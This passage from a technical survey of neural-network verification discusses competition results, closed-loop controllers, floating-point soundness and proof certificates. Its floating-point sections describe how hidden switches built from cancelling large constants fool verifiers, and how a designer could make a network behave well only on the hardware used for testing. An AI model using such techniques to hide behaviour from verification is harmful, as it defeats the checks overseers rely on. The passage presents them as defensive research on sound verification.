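| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

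At 2/255, the undecided share is more than twice as large for the wider network as for the standard one. The wider network's proven robustness is lower, but either network could be the more robust, because adding the undecided images to the proven ones gives an upper limit of 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the standard one. At 8/255, width makes almost no difference to the undecided share.

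Current tools can handle a very large network if only a few of its inputs vary. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, and six tools besides α,β-CROWN solved at least 96% of the instances. With so few inputs, a tool can divide the input region into small boxes. By contrast, an aerospace benchmark in the extended track has 1.2 million inputs. Four tools solved all six of its instances, but always by finding a counterexample rather than proving the property.

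Region size matters because a larger region leaves more units undecided. The MetaRoom benchmark has image classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, and three tools solved 99 of its 100 instances. But its regions allow only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimeter or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, so the result is little evidence of how the tools would handle the movements of a real robot.

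In the table of classifiers, fewer cases are undecided at 8/255 than at 2/255, which seems to be the opposite effect, but each network was trained for its own region size. Training for a larger region probably makes a network easier to bound but much less accurate. Isolating the effect of region size would require verifying the same network on regions of several sizes.

The clearest comparison of the effect of training comes from ARCH-COMP, a separate competition in which networks control simulated systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained on individual states, as is usual, and the other on whole sets of states so that small errors would matter less. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach,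 a relative of α,β-CROWN, had to split the starting region into 640 boxes for the first controller but only 25 for the second. Because the controllers have the same architecture and task, training explains the difference.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests tools on networks like those in the hardness proofs. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random 3SAT formula with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four tools solved every instance within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. NP-hardness doesn't rule out such success on random formulas of moderate size.

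### The largest networks in the competition

VGG16, with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The input regions allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to the entire image. The benchmark's description doesn't include how far each pixel may change, so the result doesn't establish robustness to changes of any particular strength.

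The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, and some of them use transformers. Each one takes a requested distance and four numbers that control the scene, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that this estimate stays within a narrow interval around the requested distance, so the benchmark is close to an output-range problem. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 instances, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. Only five inputs vary, each within a small interval.

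Transformers are much harder when the whole image can vary. The transformer benchmark has two networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. They have only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use a simpler component in place of standard layer normalization. Each color value may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Even so, α,β-CROWN couldn't decide 77 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each. Current language models have billions of parameters, so we can infer little about them from results for networks of this size.

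In the safeNLP benchmark, which concerns chatbots, the verified networks are two small classifiers with 128 ReLUs. One detects whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, and the other detects medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which form a point in the classifier's input space. Each input region is the smallest box containing the points for several rewordings of a sentence. The two best tools solved all 1,080 instances, finding 662 violations and proving 418 properties. Each proof covers every point in its box, but the language model may map another paraphrase to a point outside it.

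### What yes-or-no questions leave out

A correct answer in the competition shows only that a tool's bound was tight enough for one threshold, so the competition doesn't measure how tightly a tool can bound an output. For example, the small network's linear bound of 4 proves that y1 never exceeds 4.5 on the square just as well as the true maximum of 3 does, but proving that y1 never exceeds 3.1 requires a tighter bound.

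A yes-or-no tool can find a range by bisection, but the later steps test thresholds close to the true extreme, where proofs are usually hardest. The lattice benchmark instead chooses its thresholds at random. SobolBox, which estimates ranges by sampling and local search, solved all 32 lattice instances, although its "holds" answers are not proofs. It also solved all 60 instances of another control benchmark. Its estimated ranges were accurate enough for these thresholds, but they don't guarantee anything about other outputs.

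Since 2025, tools have earned the same score for an answer in one second as for one just before the time limit. Many teams also adjust their tools' settings for each benchmark, so an ordinary user may get worse results. NeuralSAT's team says its tool needs no such tuning.

### Controllers that run in a loop

In a closed loop, each command affects the network's next input, so an error in one enclosure can grow over many steps. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, and each step adds the network's command u = −x/2 to x. The true state halves at every step. But a tool that stores only the separate ranges of x and u must allow x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so its range for the next state is [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the range is about [−58, 58], although the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

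Better tools keep formulas that relate the command to the state, which removes most of this error. They still have to approximate the network and the machine's motion at each step. Any extra states these approximations include enlarge the network's next input region, which may leave more units undecided and loosen the bounds.

The 2026 ARCH competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks. The controllers in the benchmarks have at most about a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, much smaller than many networks that tools can analyze in a single pass. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove five properties. The fourth, immrax, solves a slightly different problem because it treats the controller as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

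| System | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, usual training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | not proved | no result listed | not proved |

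For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only after narrowing the range of each varying starting value to a hundredth of its original width.

In the docking test, CORA's enclosure grew out of control, although the simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the property, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on distance. But JuliaReach proved the same property once the range of starting velocities was halved, so the size of the starting region matters too.

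Frequent control steps make verification harder. In a test where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified this case only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original region's volume.

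## Does a computed bound hold for the network as it runs on a computer?

A computed bound does not automatically hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. In an ordinary network, the rounding errors are tiny and matter only when a proof succeeds by a very narrow margin. However, someone who chooses the weights can make these errors large enough to hide completely different behavior from the verifier. The verifier is also a program, and its own rounding errors and bugs can make the bound wrong.

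### How rounding changes a sum

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which keep 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. So when a computer adds 3 to 16,777,216, it rounds the exact sum, 16,777,219, to 16,777,220.

Suppose we give the small network two more hidden units, h3 and h4, which both output 16,777,216 for every input, and compute

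y1 = h1 + h2 + 1 + h3 − h4.

On real numbers the new units cancel, so the greatest value of y1 on the square is still 3. At (1, 0), h1 and h2 are both 1. A computer gets 3 if it works out h3 − h4 first. Adding from left to right instead gives 3, then 16,777,220, and finally 4. This output of 4 exceeds the proven bound even though the proof contains no mistake.

Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, but their sums can have thousands of terms, and the order of addition depends on the software and hardware. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that fast methods for computing convolutions give different outputs depending on how programmers optimized them. Outputs can also vary between runs on the same system, which *TAO* (2025) attributes partly to how computers schedule parallel work.

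### Verified networks that broke their bounds

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for violations in ordinary trained networks. They used MIPVerify, the MILP tool, on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted change would alter its label. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering the label and added tiny random noise, hoping that rounding errors would alter it.

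They tested the attack on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five implementations of convolution, for a total of 320 cases. The attack succeeded in 82 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

All these failures are borderline, since the darkened images had almost no margin left. CROWN's looser bounds could not prove any of the darkened MNIST images safe, so this attack could not show that CROWN was wrong. But Jia and Rinard also got a wrong result from CROWN by using a network they designed themselves.

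In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues added a hidden switch to Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST classifier, which has 4,804 ReLUs and for which MIPVerify had reported a robust error of 4.38%. The switch changes the predicted label when one corner pixel becomes slightly brighter. It relies on a sum of very large numbers that cancel, as in the example above. Rounding in the MILP solver made the switch look permanently off, so MIPVerify again reported 4.38% when the correct figure was 100%.

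Zombori and colleagues also found a defense against this attack. They change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which disables the switch about half the time and leaves the classifier's accuracy the same. When they verified a network whose switch still worked after the change, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

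In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether a loose method is conservative enough to remain valid despite rounding errors. The method proves that a label cannot change within distance ε if the margin is greater than L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin. The program implementing it used exact fractions and was formally proved correct, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network.

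On three normally trained networks, Murray found failures only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of ordinary 8-bit images at the usual values of ε found none. Murray then added large constants to one layer of each network and canceled them in the next. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the method still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search found violations for 24 of these. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, it found violations for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

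### Outward rounding

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes a mode that does this, so its bounds contain the exact result on real numbers. The mode works only on CPUs, not GPUs, and users can switch it off to save time.

Of the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues describe in the 2026 competition report, only PyRAT is claimed to be floating-point sound, and only on ordinary processors. Its team chose a machine with a graphics processor that year, so the claim may not cover all of PyRAT's competition results.

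A bound computed with outward rounding can still miss the deployed network's output. Slides from the car-parts company Continental (2026), which summarize work from a 2025 machine-learning conference, give an example with 64-bit floating-point numbers. This format can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but not 2^53 + 1.

| Order of addition | Result on a computer | Bounds with outward rounding |
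|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 2^53 + 2. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the network in the first, the verifier's interval does not contain the network's result. A malicious designer can use such a sum to detect whether the network is running on an ordinary processor or a graphics processor, and make it behave well only on the type used for testing. Continental describes two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that handle different orders of addition, but the team had not published them as of February 2026.

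### A margin for rounding error

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, such as ε = 0.1 when 0.09999 would do, does not guarantee that the bound holds on a computer, because nobody has shown that the extra 0.00001 covers the rounding errors. In the altered small network, for example, the error occurs at (1, 0) however much we enlarge the square.

Murray instead calculates how large the rounding errors can be. When a computer adds n products, the result differs from the exact sum by at most

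((1 + u)^n − 1) · (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2^−24 for float32. (There is also a negligible term for numbers extremely close to zero.) The formula holds for any order of addition. For the last sum in the altered small network, n is 5 and the absolute values add up to at most 33,554,435, so the error is at most about 10. The guaranteed upper bound on y1 rises from 3 to about 13, which is loose but does cover the 4 that the computer produced. In the original network, the last sum has three terms that add up to at most 3, and its error is below one millionth.

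Murray carries these limits through all the layers. The label is then safe if the computed margin at x is greater than

L·ε + E(x) + E(ball),

where E(x) limits the rounding error in the margin at x, and E(ball) limits it at every input within ε of x. The method needs both terms because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the network on real numbers. Rounding can make the output jump however close two inputs are.

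The stricter test certifies fewer inputs. A second version recovers some of the lost inputs by also running the network with 64-bit numbers and measuring the actual errors and the sizes of the hidden values. The table gives the share of test inputs each version certified.

| Dataset | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case limits | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
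| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs have many more numbers, which makes them much longer as vectors. Rounding errors grow with that length, while the permitted change is small. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 percentage points. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing on any dataset. It also certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual ε, so it accepted none of the false certificates.

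Each input took only a few milliseconds, so the method's main drawback is lost certificates. Murray compared it with ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding in the network. Even in a version that undercounted float32 errors, ERAN lost most of its certificates on three of five image networks. Murray's theory has computer-checked proofs, but the Python program that applies the theory does not, and the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

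### Modeling or fixing the arithmetic

Another remedy is to verify the exact sequence of floating-point operations. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't specify these operations in enough detail. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes studies that instead write the network as a program, usually in C, and apply tools for verifying software. Solvers can represent floating-point arithmetic exactly, but Jia and Rinard note that practical network verifiers avoided this because it was too slow. Such a proof also covers only one implementation, so it no longer applies if a new library adds the same numbers in a different order.

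Quantization avoids the problem by changing the network. Suppose every weight and every unit's output is a multiple of 1/16. Each product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum. If the computer's error in each sum is always below 1/512, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact answer, regardless of the order in which the computer adds the terms. But the designers have to build and train the network this way from the start.

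### Running the counterexamples

An answer of "violated" is easy to check. In the 2025 competition, when tools disagreed, the tool that answered "violated" had to supply an input. Kaulen and colleagues ran the network on that input with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignored any output values the tool listed.

Competitions before 2026 also accepted small violations of the specification's limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because a property can hold exactly but fail once its limits are relaxed. In 2026, a tool reporting a violation had to give an input that satisfied its limits exactly, and the organizers ran a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the network's output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer couldn't count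 against a tool that had answered "holds".

ONNX Runtime also rounds. If it added from left to right, the altered small network would violate y1 ≤ 3.5 at (1, 0), and the rules would penalize a tool that had correctly proved this property in exact real arithmetic.

### Planted counterexamples

This check can't expose a false "holds" result if no tool finds a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built in known counterexamples by training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs and classify everything around them correctly. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, 206 in total. If a tool reports "holds" for a property that has one of these counterexamples, the tool must be wrong.

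Three of the four verifiers tested gave wrong answers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average pooling, which replaces small blocks of values with their averages. Both tools used a library that assumed the blocks never overlap. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false properties as proved, 10 on a tanh network and 19 on transformers. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in the way it uses an outside solver, but the cause is unknown.

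PyRAT gave no wrong answers, though it couldn't run the transformers. The 2024 version of Marabou also gave none and had the same limitation.

In 2023 Marabou also reported proofs for every instance of the competition's transformer benchmark, but these later turned out to be unsound. This is another reason to be cautious about ACT's perfect result on the same benchmark in 2026, although ACT's developers compare its bounds with sample runs to catch errors.

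### Proof certificates

Planted counterexamples can reveal a faulty verifier but can't show that a particular answer is right. A proof certificate can show this, because a separate, much simpler program can check it. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible.

Suppose a verifier claims that y1 ≤ 3.5 on the square. In the case where both units are active, a counterexample would have to satisfy

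x1 ≤ 1 and −2·x1 ≤ −2.5,

where the second inequality is another way of writing 2·x1 + 1 ≥ 3.5. Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate for this case, called a Farkas certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what the checker has to confirm: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the remaining constant is negative. For a complete proof, the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every input and that each has a valid certificate.

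The check does not rely on the solver that found the multipliers being correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* stores the multipliers as fractions so that the checker can use exact arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could affect the check too. Other researchers have since written a checker that is formally proved correct.

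Few verifiers produce certificates. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues combined Marabou with a logic solver to produce proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. Proof size is another obstacle, because long searches produce very large proofs. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the same team removed unnecessary proof steps. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

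These certificates remove the need to trust the verifier, but they usually apply to the network computed in real-number arithmetic. The altered small network has a valid certificate for y1 ≤ 3.5, but a computer that adds from left to right still outputs 4.
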